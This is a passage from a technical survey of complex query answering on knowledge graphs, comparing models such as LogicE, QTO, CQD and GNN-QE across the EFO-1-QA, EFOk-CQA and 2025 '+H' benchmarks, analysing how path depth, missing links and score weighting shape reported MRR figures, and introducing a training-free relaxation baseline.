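The kind of error a predictor makes also matters. On NELL995, AnyCQ with NBFNet scored 76.2 on 2p and 72.3 on 3p. With ULTRA, which had not been trained on that graph, it scored 76.0 on 2p but only 23.0 on 3p. Olejniczak and colleagues found that ULTRA was marking too many links as true. AnyCQ must have missed most of the correct answers, because answering "yes" too often could not alone push the score so far below 66.7. When nearly every entity looks promising, the labels no longer guide the search, and each extra variable multiplies the number of combinations to try.

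## Training on short paths and testing on longer ones: the EFO-1-QA experiment

AnyCQ's largest queries have many conditions and cycles but no single chain whose length could be varied. Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of greater depth in 2021, in the paper that introduced the EFO-1-QA benchmark. They trained a model on short paths and tested it on paths of up to five links.

### 301 query types from one grammar

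EFO-1-QA writes each query type as nested brackets, in the style of the programming language Lisp. An anchor is (e), p and i have their usual meanings, and u and n stand for "or" and "not". The 2i1p type, for example, is

(p,(i,(p,(e)),(p,(e)))).

Operations in the innermost brackets run first. Nesting the operations in every way the grammar allows, with at most three anchors and at most three projections on any chain, gives 301 query types, compared with 14 in Ren and Leskovec's set.

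A program fills each query type with relations and anchor entities from a real knowledge graph, then finds the answers. It discards answers that can be found from the training links alone, and keeps only queries with 1 to 100 answers.

### LogicE

For the path experiment, Wang and colleagues used LogicE, the best of the three models they tested. LogicE is a query-embedding model from *Logic Embeddings for Complex Query Answering* (Luus, Sen and colleagues, 2021). Its simpler version represents each entity and each query as a list of 800 numbers between 0 and 1. Each number is the truth value of an unnamed property the model has learned.

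- **Projection:** a neural network takes the current list and a vector for the relation, and produces a new list.
- **Intersection:** for each property, the new value is max(0, 1 − Σ wⱼ(1 − tⱼ)), where tⱼ is the property's value for condition j and wⱼ is a weight between 0 and 1 from a second network.
- **Negation:** replace each value t with 1 − t.
- **Distance from an entity to a query:** the average absolute difference between the two lists.

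If a property has the value 0.9 for one condition and 0.7 for another, and both weights are 1, its value for the intersection is 1 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.6. Lowering the second condition's weight to 0.5 raises this value to 0.75. Only the projection network has to learn facts about the graph, and every step of a path uses this same network.

### From one link to five

Wang and colleagues trained LogicE on three different sets of FB15k-237 queries and tested each version on paths of one to five links. The MRR scores were:

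| Tested on | Trained on 1p | Trained on 1p and 2p | Trained on 1p, 2p and 3p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1p | 19.36 | 19.22 | 17.81 |
| 2p | 4.98 | 9.01 | 9.45 |
| 3p | 3.95 | 7.98 | 9.59 |
| 4p | 3.17 | 7.22 | 9.52 |
| 5p | 2.93 | 7.15 | 9.32 |

The model trained only on single links scores three-quarters lower on two-link (2p) queries than on one-link queries. During training, its projection network receives only the list of a single entity, but in a 2p query it also receives its own output, which stands for a set such as "winners of the Orion Prize". Adding 2p queries to the training nearly doubles the 2p score and more than doubles the scores on 4p and 5p queries, which are still absent from the training.

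When training also includes 3p queries, the scores are almost level from two links to five. Adding these queries helps more on the unseen lengths than on 3p itself, with gains of 2.3 points on 4p and 1.6 on 3p. This is probably because the network has now been trained on inputs that it produced from its own earlier output. The input to a fourth or fifth step is much like the input to the third, so no new skill is needed. Hupkes and colleagues call this kind of generalisation productivity, and LogicE shows it once its training includes some depth.

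The score on single links (1p), however, fell by 1.55 points. This loss may be specific to that mix of training queries, because LogicE scored 20.71 on 1p, 10.70 on 2p and 10.18 on 3p after training on Ren and Leskovec's full set, which adds intersections and negation. Wang and colleagues concluded that nobody yet knows how to choose which query types to train on.

Work on a different kind of graph supports the main result. *Query Embedding on Hyper-relational Knowledge Graphs* (2021) studied links that carry extra details, such as the year someone took a job. Its model did well on 2i1p and 1p2i after training on the five usual types, but much worse after training only on 1p. CQD-A, by contrast, did well on 3p after calibration on a small sample of 2i queries. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) takes that result as evidence that link predictors already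 have a form of compositionality. The difference probably arises because CQD-A starts every step from a real entity's vector, while LogicE starts from an approximate set.

In a follow-up, some of the same researchers shifted their focus from query types to single operations. In *Meta Operator for Complex Query Answering on Knowledge Graphs*, Yin and two co-authors (2024) trained general versions of the operators that adapt to their place in a query, and found this more effective than ordinary training.

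### What the level scores leave open

LogicE's scores after training on 1p, 2p and 3p may instead stay level on longer paths because it relies mostly on the last relations in a chain. LMPNN kept three-quarters of its 3p score when it had no information about the anchor or the first relation. Replacing the anchor of each 5p query with a random entity would help to show whether LogicE behaves similarly. If its score barely changed, the model would not be following the chain.

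Every 4p and 5p answer depends on at least one missing link, but the exact number is also unknown because Wang and colleagues did not count them. Most answers in the standard benchmarks need only one predicted link. If that also holds here, a typical 5p query combines one predicted link with four facts from the training graph. The experiment would then show that LogicE can add known links to a chain with little loss of accuracy, but it would provide little evidence about chains of several predicted links.

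Luus and colleagues ran a test with no missing links. They trained on the training, validation and test links together, so every chain in the test was known. The table gives the percentage of answers ranked in the top three on the original Query2Box queries for FB15k-237. EmQL is a 2020 model designed to retrieve known facts faithfully.

| Model | Links behind the answers | 1p | 2p | 3p | 3p as share of 1p |
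|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicE | Some missing | 46.1 | 28.6 | 24.8 | 54% |
| LogicE | All known | 81.5 | 54.2 | 46.0 | 56% |
| EmQL | Some missing | 37.7 | 34.9 | 34.3 | 91% |
| EmQL | All known | 100.0 | 99.5 | 94.7 | 95% |

LogicE loses the same proportion of its score with depth whether or not links are missing, so missing links can't be the whole cause of its drop. EmQL loses very little in either case. It stores each set's embedding with a "sketch", a compact record of which entities the set contains. Without the sketch, EmQL's 3p score on known links falls from 94.7 to 39.9. For these two models, at least, much of the drop in accuracy on chains seems to come from losing information about the intermediate entities.

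### From two conditions to four

Wang and colleagues ran a matching experiment on intersections. Here LogicE trained on 1p and 2i, with or without 3i:

| Trained on | 2i | 3i | 4i |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1p, 2i | 32.24 | 41.66 | 52.37 |
| 1p, 2i, 3i | 31.97 | 42.67 | 52.70 |

Scores rise by about 20 points as the formula doubles in size, and training on 3i makes hardly any difference. Even on 2i queries, scores are far higher than on 1p queries.

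Extra conditions help because each one removes wrong candidates. Suppose 1,000 wrong entities fit one condition, and each further condition excludes nine-tenths of those remaining. Two conditions leave 100 wrong entities, three leave 10 and four leave 1. The right answer always remains, because the benchmark includes only queries that have one. If one of the four links behind a 4i answer is missing, the other three still point to that answer, whereas a path has no other link to make up for a missing one. Each projection in a 4i query also starts from an anchor, so the network never has to process its own output.

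### Depth and anchors together

The full benchmark allows both numbers to vary. These are LogicE's MRR scores on FB15k-237, averaged over all the query types in each group:

| Anchors | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.71 | 10.70 | 10.18 |
| 2 | 15.86 | 10.27 | 9.67 |
| 3 | 14.06 | 10.56 | 10.06 |

In every row, adding a second projection lowers the score much more than adding a third. At depth one, extra anchors also lower the score, which looks odd after the intersection experiment. This happens because these groups mix "and" with "or" and "not". An anchor joined by "or" adds candidates instead of removing them, and "not an expert in optics" excludes almost nobody, so the number of anchors is a poor substitute for the number of conditions. Wang and colleagues could not conclude from this table alone that more complex queries are harder.

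The size of the depth effect also depends on which single-link (1p) queries the test includes. On Ren and Leskovec's test, LogicE scored 41.3 on 1p and 10.4 on 3p. On EFO-1-QA, its 1p score was half as high and its 3p score was almost the same, so the 3p score was 49 per cent of the 1p score instead of 25 per cent. BetaE showed the same pattern.

The apparent effect of depth depends partly on the measure. Wang and colleagues also gave each model the true number of answers, N, and computed the share of its top N entities that were correct. By this measure LogicE scored 15.6 on 1p, 15.3 on 2p and 17.3 on 3p, so it did better on three links than on one. Deeper queries tend to have more answers, which gives the model more guesses under this measure but not under MRR, so this measure probably overstates accuracy on long chains.

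### One query, several scores

Many different formulas have exactly the same meaning. "Where do people work who won the Orion Prize or are experts in optics?" can be written in at least three ways:

- Combine the two groups of people, then find their employers.
- Find the employers of each group, then combine the employers.
- Replace "A or B" with "not (not A and not B)", then find the employers.

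On any complete graph, all three forms return the same companies, but LogicE ranks the companies differently for each form. Wang and colleagues compared such forms across the benchmark and found that moving every "or" to the end beat replacing it with "and" and "not" on 88 per cent of query types and lost on the rest. Moving "or" to the end did slightly worse than leaving the query as first written, which won on 53 per cent. No form was best for every type. The grouping of conditions also affected the score. Intersecting all four conditions of a 4i query at once scored 52.37, compared with 51.78 for intersecting them two at a time.

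Fixed rules can have the same fault, so poor learning need not be the cause. Under CQD's product rules, if statements A, B and C each have the value 0.5, "A and (B or C)" has the value 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. The equivalent "(A and B) or (A and C)" has the value 1 − 0.75² ≈ 0.44, because the rules treat the two copies of A as independent evidence. Classical logic's guarantee that the two forms agree applies only when every value is 0 or 1.

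Whatever the cause, the result is evidence against the view that these models compute the logical meaning of a query. A system that did so would rank the answers identically for every equivalent form. LogicE applies a series of approximate operations, and its errors depend on which operations it performs and in what order. A difference in score between two query types may therefore partly reflect which equivalent form was used to write each one.

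### EFOk-CQA: cycles and pairs of answers

Yin, Fei and colleagues (2023), in *EFOk-CQA*, built a larger benchmark that avoids the mixture of "and" and "or". It has 741 query types, each a set of conditions joined only by "and", with at most one negated atom. Some contain cycles or two relations between the same pair of variables, and 490 of them ask for pairs of entities. Yin and colleagues grouped the rest by the number of anchors and the number of intermediate variables. LogicE's MRR scores on FB15k-237 were:

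| Anchors | No intermediate variable | One, plain | Two, plain | Two, with a doubled link | Two, with a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.4 | 19.0 | 11.0 | 8.5 | 16.8 |
| 2 | 36.7 | 21.2 | 16.5 | 16.1 | 27.3 |
| 3 | 55.5 | 34.6 | 22.3 | 22.0 | 37.5 |

Extra anchors raise the score in every column, and extra intermediate variables usually lower it. The exception is a rise from 17.4 to 19.0 in the top row, which involves a group of only two query types. The number of intermediate variables does not exactly measure depth, since two of them can lie on separate branches.

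All six models that Yin and colleagues tested scored much higher on cyclic queries than on plain ones of the same size. The proof that cycles are computationally hard is about the time an exact search takes, so it doesn't conflict with this result. For a model that approximates, a cycle is one more condition that helps to exclude wrong answers. LogicE computes one list for each variable from the lists before it and intersects the results where they meet, without checking that the cycle closes on a single entity.

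Training on a narrow range of shapes hurt accuracy here. On plain queries with one intermediate variable, LMPNN, which trains on complex queries, scored 28.8 to CQD's 26.2. On queries with two intermediate variables and a cycle, a shape absent from LMPNN's training, CQD scored higher, 31.9 to 29.4.

Queries for pairs were far harder. For each correct pair, Yin and colleagues checked whether both members were in the top ten of their own rankings. For FIT, the best model, this happened 29.2 per cent of the time. They then estimated the pair's rank among all possible pairs, ordering the pairs by the sum of their members' ranks. If the members rank third and fifth, 23 other pairs come first, so the pair misses the top ten. On this stricter test, FIT and CQD both scored 6.4 per cent, and the other models scored lower.

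Much of the difficulty is that these models rank each variable separately. For a query about prize winners and their employers, a model might rank Ada and Ben at the top of one list and Northgate and Southgate at the top of the other, but the lists don't show that Ada works for Northgate.

The queries in EFOk-CQA are no deeper than those in its predecessor. EFOk-CQA excludes any query in which a variable or anchor is more than three links from a target, so it has no 4p or 5p queries.

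## Counting the missing links: the 2025 re-examination of the benchmarks

In a 2025 paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference, Gregucci and colleagues counted how many of the links behind each answer in the standard test sets were missing, which Wang and colleagues had not done for their 4p and 5p answers. Almost every answer, even to a three-link path, depended on a single missing link. Gregucci and colleagues then built new test sets with many answers that need two, three or four predictions, so that path length and the number of missing links can vary separately.

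### Reducing an answer to a simpler query

The count starts from an answer's easiest reasoning tree, the one with the fewest missing links. Deleting the links that the training graph already contains leaves a smaller pattern, and the answer "reduces" to the query type with that shape. The film query from earlier, for actors in films shot in New York and distributed on Blu-ray, has answers that reduce in four ways:

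| Answer | Film | Missing links | Reduces to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirsten Dunst | *Spider-Man 2* | one | 1p |
| J. Bryant | *When in Rome* | one condition on the film, and the actor's part in it | 2p |
| K. Chandler | *King Kong* | both conditions on the film | 2i |
| Andy Serkis | *King Kong* | all three | 2i1p (no reduction) |

Abbasi and Heindorf describe how a program can make this check by running the query several times, restricting each atom to either training links or test links. A 2p answer reduces to 1p if it appears when one atom uses training links and the other uses test links. If it appears only when both use test links, it is a full-inference answer.

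A 3p answer with one missing link is labelled as reducing to 1p, whether that link is at the start, in the middle or at the end of the path.

### Almost every answer needs one prediction

Grouped by the number of missing links, Gregucci and colleagues' percentages are:

| Type | One missing: FB15k-237 | NELL995 | Two missing: FB15k-237 | NELL995 | Three missing: FB15k-237 | NELL995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
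| 2p | 98.1 | 97.6 | 1.9 | 2.4 | – | – |
| 3p | 97.2 | 95.6 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2i | 96.0 | 94.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | – | – |
| 3i | 91.6 | 87.4 | 8.2 | 12.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2i1p | 96.7 | 96.2 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1p2i | 86.8 | 49.5 | 13.0 | 49.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The one large exception is 1p2i on NELL995, where half the answers need two predictions. On FB15k-237, only 0.1 per cent of 3p answers need three predictions, or about 160 of the 159,699 that Abbasi and Heindorf counted.

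Splitting the links at random makes this skew almost inevitable. About 6.6 per cent of the links in FB15k-237 are test links. If each link on a three-link path independently had that chance of being missing, about 93 per cent of the paths with at least one missing link would lack exactly one, 7 per cent two, and 0.2 per cent all three. The real shares are even more skewed because the count uses only the easiest route to each answer.

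The benchmarks inherited this split from link prediction, where the task was to predict one link at a time. Gregucci and colleagues call the split arbitrary, and the calculation above supports them. If half of all links were missing, a third of the two-link paths with at least one missing link would lack both. Real graphs can have gaps of that size, as Freebase's missing birthplaces show.

### Rebuilding an overall score

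GNN-QE's MRR on 2p queries for FB15k-237 is 14.7. Its score is 14.8 on the answers with one missing link and 4.7 on those with two. Weighting these by their shares gives

0.981 × 14.8 + 0.019 × 4.7 = 14.6,

which matches the published figure apart from rounding and the order of averaging. The second term contributes less than 0.1 points. If GNN-QE had ranked every answer with two missing links first, its overall score would have been about 16.4, still below QTO's 16.6. The standard 2p score therefore reveals almost nothing about a model's ability to chain two predictions.

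The overall score also hides differences in how the models rank. QTO has the highest overall 2p score on FB15k-237, but on answers with both links missing it scores 4.0, below ConE's 5.2. Seven query types can contain both kinds of answer, and the model with the best overall score is not the best on full-inference answers for five of them on FB15k-237 and six on NELL995.

Gregucci and colleagues describe an answer with one missing link as no harder than link prediction. Their own scores on the standard FB15k-237 queries contradict this:

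| Answers with one missing link | 1p | 2p | 3p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNN-QE | 42.8 | 14.8 | 12.0 |
| ConE | 41.8 | 12.8 | 11.0 |
| CQD | 46.7 | 13.3 | 7.8 |
| QTO | 46.7 | 16.7 | 15.8 |

Every answer in this table requires predicting one missing link, yet every model scores about two-thirds lower on 2p than on 1p. A growing number of missing links therefore can't be the main reason scores drop with depth on the standard benchmarks. One difference from 1p is that the missing link in a 2p query may start from any of the intermediate entities, and the query doesn't specify which one.

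### CQD-Hybrid and the value of known links

If most links needed for an answer are in the training graph, a method that stores them exactly should do well. Gregucci and colleagues tested this with CQD-Hybrid, which maps the link predictor's scores to between 0 and 0.9 and gives every training link a score of 1. It uses CQD's trained predictor without further training.

| MRR on FB15k-237 | 2p | 3p | 2i | 3i | 1p2i | 2i1p |
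|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQD | 13.2 | 7.8 | 35.0 | 48.5 | 27.5 | 20.7 |
| CQD-Hybrid | 15.0 | 11.0 | 37.6 | 52.7 | 31.2 | 24.0 |

On NELL995, CQD-Hybrid even beat QTO on 3i, 1p2i and 2i1p, despite lacking QTO's rescaled scores and exact search.

The gain comes entirely from answers with some known links. On 2i queries for FB15k-237, CQD-Hybrid raised the score from 35.8 to 38.7 when one link was missing, but lowered it from 7.3 to 3.8 when both were. A made-up example shows how the score can fall. Suppose the right answer's two missing links each score 0.4, for a product of 0.16. A wrong entity meets one condition through a training link and scores 0.2 on the other. If the predictor gives the training link a score of 0.7, the wrong entity's product is 0.14 and the right answer ranks higher. If look-up raises that score to 1, the wrong entity's product is 0.20 and it ranks higher instead.

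Gregucci and colleagues conclude that memorised training links explain much of the high performance on the old benchmarks. The experiment shows directly that exact knowledge of those links improves performance, but it is weaker evidence about how much other neural models have memorised. CQD's predictor had been trained on the same links, yet looking them up still improved performance, so the predictor had memorised them far from perfectly.

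### Are "or" queries really hard?

GNN-QE scores 16.2 on 2u queries for FB15k-237, compared with 42.8 on single-link (1p) queries, even though a 2u answer has to meet only one of two conditions and one correct prediction should be enough to find it. Gregucci and colleagues attribute the gap to a flaw in the benchmark. Their example is a query for films that were released in Norway or had a make-up artist in the crew. *The Wolfman* meets both conditions, and both links are missing from the training graph. *The Exorcist* meets only one, so the other link in its reasoning tree doesn't exist even in the full graph. When they removed answers like *The Exorcist*, GNN-QE's score rose to 40.7 and UltraQuery's rose from 13.2 to 33.6.

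However, *The Exorcist* is a valid answer to an "or" question. The filter keeps only films that would also answer the corresponding "and" question. The model has two chances to find these films, so higher scores on them are expected and don't show that the difficulty of the other answers was artificial. An entity that meets only one condition has to compete with plausible wrong candidates for both, which is a real difficulty of "or" queries. The filter also lowered GNN-QE's score on 2u1p from 13.4 to 9.7, so it doesn't make "or" queries easier in general.

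### Three new benchmarks

For the new test sets, Gregucci and colleagues sampled queries until they had 10,000 answers for each type a query can reduce to, and another 10,000 that do not reduce. A 3p test set therefore has 30,000 answers, 10,000 each with one, two and three missing links. They also added 4p and 4i queries, with 40,000 answers each. For query types that cannot reduce, such as 1p, they kept the old queries on the two existing graphs.

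FB15k237+H and NELL995+H use the same graphs and the same split into training and test links as the earlier benchmarks, so the existing trained models could run on them unchanged. ICEWS18+H is built from dated records of political events, with relations such as "make statement" and "consult". Gregucci and colleagues sorted these links by date and used the first 80 per cent for training, the next 10 per cent for validation and the last 10 per cent for testing. They then removed the dates. Where an event recurred, they kept only its first occurrence, so every test link is an event that had not happened before.

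Even single links are hard to predict in ICEWS18+H, which tests models on future events. On 1p queries, QTO scores 16.6 there, compared with 46.7 on FB15k237+H and 60.3 on NELL995+H, and ConE scores only 3.5. QTO's overall scores on ICEWS18+H are 2.6 for 2p, 1.4 for 3p and 1.1 for 4p. Random splits probably overstate how well models predict links, although predicting future events is also a different task from filling gaps in a record of the past.

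### Path length and missing links, separated

These are QTO's scores on paths, with the number of missing links across the top:

| Type | FB15k237+H: one | two | three | four | NELL995+H: one | two | three | four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1p | 46.7 | – | – | – | 60.3 | – | – | – |
| 2p | 14.4 | 3.8 | – | – | 25.9 | 7.7 | – | – |
| 3p | 21.4 | 5.8 | 3.0 | – | 42.1 | 15.3 | 5.2 | – |
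| 4p | 18.2 | 21.7 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 54.4 | 29.1 | 12.4 | 4.9 |

The first two rows split the drop from 1p to 2p into two steps. On FB15k237+H, adding a known link to a missing one cuts the score by a factor of about three, from 46.7 to 14.4. If the added link is also missing, the score falls by a further factor of nearly four, to 3.8. A model that always ranked the correct answer 26th would score about the same.

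Lengthening a query beyond two links does little by itself to lower QTO's score. When every link is missing, its FB15k237+H score is 3.8 for 2p, 3.0 for 3p and 3.2 for 4p. When only one is missing, the score is higher for 3p and 4p than for 2p. This rise probably comes from how the new benchmarks select answers, because on the old ones QTO's score with one missing link was slightly lower for 3p than for 2p (15.8 against 16.7 on FB15k-237, and 22.3 against 25.1 on NELL995).

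The method matters a great deal when most of the path is known, and much less when none of it is. The scores for all seven models on FB15k237+H are:

| Model | One link missing: 2p | 3p | 4p | Every link missing: 2p | 3p | 4p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQD | 7.4 | 3.7 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| CQD-Hybrid | 15.1 | 10.7 | 9.8 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| QTO | 14.4 | 21.4 | 18.2 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
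| GNN-QE | 11.8 | 16.2 | 16.1 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| UltraQuery | 9.5 | 14.0 | 14.4 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| ConE | 9.9 | 10.1 | 12.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| CLMPT | 6.8 | 8.3 | 11.9 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 4.1 |

CQD, CQD-Hybrid and QTO use the same link predictor, so the differences in their results must come from how they treat known links, scale the predictor's scores and search for chains. On answers with one missing link, CQD falls from 7.4 on 2p queries to 0.3 on 4p queries, while QTO reaches 18.2 on the same 4p answers. For these 4p answers, CQD has to recover the three known links from approximate scores, and its beam search can drop a needed entity at any step.

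The beam also became narrower as the paths grew longer. Gregucci and colleagues ran CQD with a beam of 512 on 2p, 8 on 3p and 2 on 4p. The first two widths came from tuning on the old benchmark, but the 4p width was untuned. A beam of two can easily lose the right chain, as in the Orion Prize example, so the 0.3 probably exaggerates the effect of path length on CQD. A run with the same wide beam for every length would measure that effect properly.

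The scores in the right half of the table vary less. When both links of a 2p query are missing, the seven models score between 3.5 and 5.1. CQD-Hybrid and QTO, the two methods that look up known links, score lowest on these queries, although they score highest on 2p queries with one link missing. CLMPT, which scores lowest on 2p queries with one link missing, has the highest score of the seven at all three query lengths when every link is missing.

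### Four missing links side by side

On FB15k237+H, when every link is missing, all seven models score higher on 4i than on 2i or 3i, even though Gregucci and colleagues designed 4i and 4p to be harder than the simpler types. QTO, for example, scores 8.0 on 2i, 8.2 on 3i and 15.6 on 4i. Its 4i score is almost five times its 4p score, although answers to both types depend on four predictions.

The number of missing links alone therefore does not measure difficulty. Each extra condition rules out wrong candidates, as in the LogicE experiment on intersections, and here it does so even when the model has to predict every link.

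Known conditions help even more. With one link missing, QTO scores 60.2 on 4i, well above its 46.7 on 1p.

More conditions help only if the individual predictions are informative. On ICEWS18+H, where single links are much harder to predict, CQD's score when every link is missing falls from 4.3 on 2i to 3.2 on 3i and 2.3 on 4i.

### Why the overall scores are so low

The new benchmarks contain equal numbers of answers at each level of reduction, so one would expect each overall score to be the plain average of its parts. It usually isn't. These are the 2p scores on FB15k237+H:

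| Model | One missing | Both missing | Plain average | Published overall | Implied weight of "one missing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QTO | 14.4 | 3.8 | 9.1 | 4.9 | 10% |
| GNN-QE | 11.8 | 4.4 | 8.1 | 5.2 | 11% |
| CQD-Hybrid | 15.1 | 3.5 | 9.3 | 4.8 | 11% |
| CLMPT | 6.8 | 5.1 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 12% |

The last column is the weight w that solves

overall = w × (one missing) + (1 − w) × (both missing).

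The weights for the remaining three models are also 10 to 12 per cent. This close agreement suggests a systematic cause rather than misprints.

The likely cause is that MRR averages over the answers to each query before it averages over the queries. Two kinds of answer that are equally numerous therefore get equal weight only if they are spread over equal numbers of queries. The sampling procedure makes this less likely, because when one kind of answer reaches its quota, the program discards further answers of that kind but keeps sampling queries for the others.

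Suppose the quota is 100 answers with one missing link and 100 with both links missing. The first query has 100 answers with one missing link, which fills that quota. Ten more queries then supply ten answers each with both links missing, and the program discards their other answers. The test set now has 100 answers of each kind, but the answers with one missing link all come from one query, while the others come from ten. The answers with one missing link therefore get a weight of 1/11, or 9 per cent.

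The real numbers fit this account. Abbasi and Heindorf found that the 20,000 2p answers on FB15k237+H came from 936 queries. A weight of 11 per cent would correspond to about 100 queries with 100 one-missing-link answers each and about 830 with 12 full-inference answers each. The instructions for the benchmark's code, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *is-cqa-complex* page, also list separate runs for the whole test set and for each group of answers, so the procedure does not make the overall score a plain average of the group scores.

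The weight of each kind of answer in the overall score varies between query types and graphs. For 2i queries on ICEWS18+H, GNN-QE scores 30.0 on answers with one link missing and 2.4 on answers with both missing. Its overall score is 16.1, almost exactly the unweighted average, so the two kinds have about equal weight. For 2i queries on FB15k237+H, answers with one link missing have only about 5 per cent of the weight.

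This changes the meaning of two of the paper's main findings. One is the steep fall in scores from the old benchmarks to the new. QTO's overall 2p score on FB15k-237 dropped from 16.6 to 4.9, but its score on answers with one missing link fell only from 16.7 to 14.4, and its score on answers with two fell from 4.0 to 3.8. Most of the overall drop comes from the new weights, because the old test gave 98 per cent of the weight to answers with one missing link and the new test gives nearly 90 per cent to answers with two.

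No model is clearly the best on the new benchmarks. On FB15k237+H, CLMPT has the highest published score for both 2p and 3p. If queries were grouped by number of missing links and each group had equal weight, CQD-Hybrid and QTO would lead on 2p, and QTO would lead on 3p by two points, with CLMPT well behind. The scores for each group are safer to use than the overall scores because they do not depend on how the groups are weighted.

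### Objections to the comparison

Even the separate groups may differ in more than the number of missing links. An answer counts as full-inference only if no easier route leads to it, which is more likely for an entity with few recorded links. Link predictors have less training data about such entities. Part of the drop in accuracy from one missing link to two may therefore come from this lack of data rather than from the need to chain predictions. A cleaner experiment would take a fixed set of queries and answers, hide one link on each path, retrain the model, and then repeat this with two and three hidden links.

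Some groups also contain few queries. UltraQuery's 3p scores on FB15k237+H are 14.0, 3.3 and 3.2 for one, two and three missing links, with an overall score of 3.5. Because the last two scores are nearly equal, the overall score implies that queries with one missing link make up about 3 per cent of the total, or only about 40 of 1,461. It would be unwise to read much into the difference between QTO's 21.4 on 3p and 18.2 on 4p.

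Gregucci and colleagues tested whether the models' rankings of 2p answers on FB15k237+H differ by more than chance. Most pairs of models differed significantly, but CQD and GNN-QE did not differ significantly from each other, and neither did ConE and CLMPT. The test compares the reciprocal ranks of individual answers. Answers to the same query share an anchor and a path of relations, so 20,000 answers to 936 queries provide much less evidence than 20,000 independent answers would.

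The sampling allowed no anchor or relation to appear in more than 20 per cent of the answers for a query type, so that a few entities or relations would not dominate. The old sets had no such limit, and the United States was an anchor in 30.1 per cent of 3i queries on FB15k-237. But many of the new sets reach the limit. On ICEWS18+H, "make statement" appears in 20 per cent of 2p, 4p, 2i, 3i and 4i queries. On FB15k237+H, the most common relation in 4p queries, also at 20 per cent, is Freebase's "gardening hint/split to", which records how editors divided an entry. A model's score on such paths may depend heavily on how well it predicts one odd relation.

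A few of the published figures are also doubtful. ConE's 1p score on NELL995+H is 53.1 in one table and 60.0 in another. QTO's score on ICEWS18+H for 4i answers with four missing links is 18.6, while no other model exceeds 2.7.

A different objection is that the count describes the graph, and a model may reach an answer without predicting the missing link. Abbasi and Heindorf give an example from FB15k237+H, a 2p query for films distributed by subsidiaries of Time Warner. One answer is *The Animatrix*. The graph includes the link showing that Warner Home Video distributed it, but lacks the link from Time Warner to Warner Home Video. Under the reduction rule, a model has to predict only that first link.

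CQD earned credit on the benchmark for ranking *The Animatrix* 14th, but it did not follow the path that makes the answer true. Its top ten candidates for a Time Warner subsidiary, including HBO, were all already recorded as subsidiaries. It then gave a high score to a false link between one of these companies and the film, probably because related companies have similar vectors. Looking up both links would have put the film at rank 9,811. In Abbasi and Heindorf's Shapley calculation, prediction in the second step improved the film's rank by 9,963 places, while prediction in the first step worsened it by 166.

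Their averages nevertheless support the basic finding about the old test sets. For each answer, they predicted only the atom whose prediction helped most and looked up all the others. Compared with look-up alone, this raised the 3p score by 26.7 points on FB15k-237, but by only 2.4 points on FB15k237+H. Choosing the atom this way requires knowing the answer, so no real system could match these scores. The contrast still shows that a single well-chosen prediction helps much more on the old queries.

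### Use of the new benchmarks since 2025

Gregucci and colleagues recommended the new sets for all later work. Some later studies have used them, including Abbasi and Heindorf's study and the tests of LVSA described earlier. *Counting Still Counts* (Brunink, Daza and colleagues, 2025) also used them, on all three graphs, to compare five existing models with a method that needs no training. It used the published overall scores, so the uneven weights carry over into its comparison.

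Other researchers still use the old queries. *Similarity-Constrained Reweighting for Complex Query Answering on Knowledge Graphs* (2026) adds preferences such as "diseases like migraine" to a query's variables and tests this with QTO, GNN-QE and UltraQuery on Ren and Leskovec's query types. It mainly examines whether the rankings match the preferences, so the number of missing links matters less.

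It matters more for *ROG* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which a large language model answers a query one operation at a time, using links retrieved from the graph at each step. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that this reduces compounding errors, with the largest gains over embedding models on the most complex queries. Those results come from standard benchmarks, where a system that retrieves known links well can gain on long paths while still making only one prediction per answer. A higher score therefore does not show that the system chains several predictions more reliably.

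## A baseline that learns nothing: query relaxation

Every model that Gregucci and colleagues tested on FB15k237+H scored very low on 2p queries with both links missing. Such scores are hard to interpret without knowing what a method with no training would get. Brunink and colleagues provided that comparison with query relaxation, a technique from database research. When a database query has few or no exact matches, relaxation loosens it, for example by replacing a named entity with a variable or dropping a condition, and returns whatever fits the looser version.

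### Removing the anchor

Their method, RELAX, ranks entities in four steps:

1. Replace every anchor with a variable. "In which cities do winners of the Orion Prize work?" becomes "in which cities do winners of anything work?"
2. For each entity, count the routes in the known graph that match the relaxed query and end there. Entities with more routes rank higher.
3. Where entities tie, count only the links of the query's last relation that end at each of them.
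4. If ties remain, count all the links that end at each tied entity, which is its in-degree.

Brunink and colleagues illustrate this with a 2p query about the baseball player Aaron Judge: "in which country is the team that Judge plays for?" The graph lacks both the link from Judge to the Yankees and the link from the Yankees to the USA. Their made-up counts are:

| Country | Routes from any player through a team | "Located in" links | In-degree | Final rank |
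|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA | 5 | 100 | not needed | 1 |
| Canada | 5 | 80 | not needed | 2 |
| Mexico | 3 | not needed | not needed | 3 |
| France | 1 | 50 | 500 | 4 |
| Spain | 1 | 50 | 450 | 5 |

RELAX ranks the right answer first, but it gives Judge the same list as every other baseball player. For a player whose team is in Mexico, the right answer would come third.

On a 1p query, RELAX ranks entities by how often they appear as the answer for that relation. For "Where was Marie Curie born?", it would rank the cities with the most recorded births first. For intersections, it multiplies the counts for the separate conditions. For "Which optics experts won the Orion Prize?", it multiplies each person's number of prizes by their number of fields of expertise, so someone with three prizes and two fields scores 6.

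RELAX needs no training, but it isn't especially fast. On FB15k237+H, a 3p query took 331 milliseconds on average. On the same dataset, 15.6 per cent of 2i1p queries reached the ten-second limit, after which RELAX used only the in-degree counts. Since the ranking depends only on the relations, a program could compute it once for each combination of relations and store it.

### Where the neural models stay ahead

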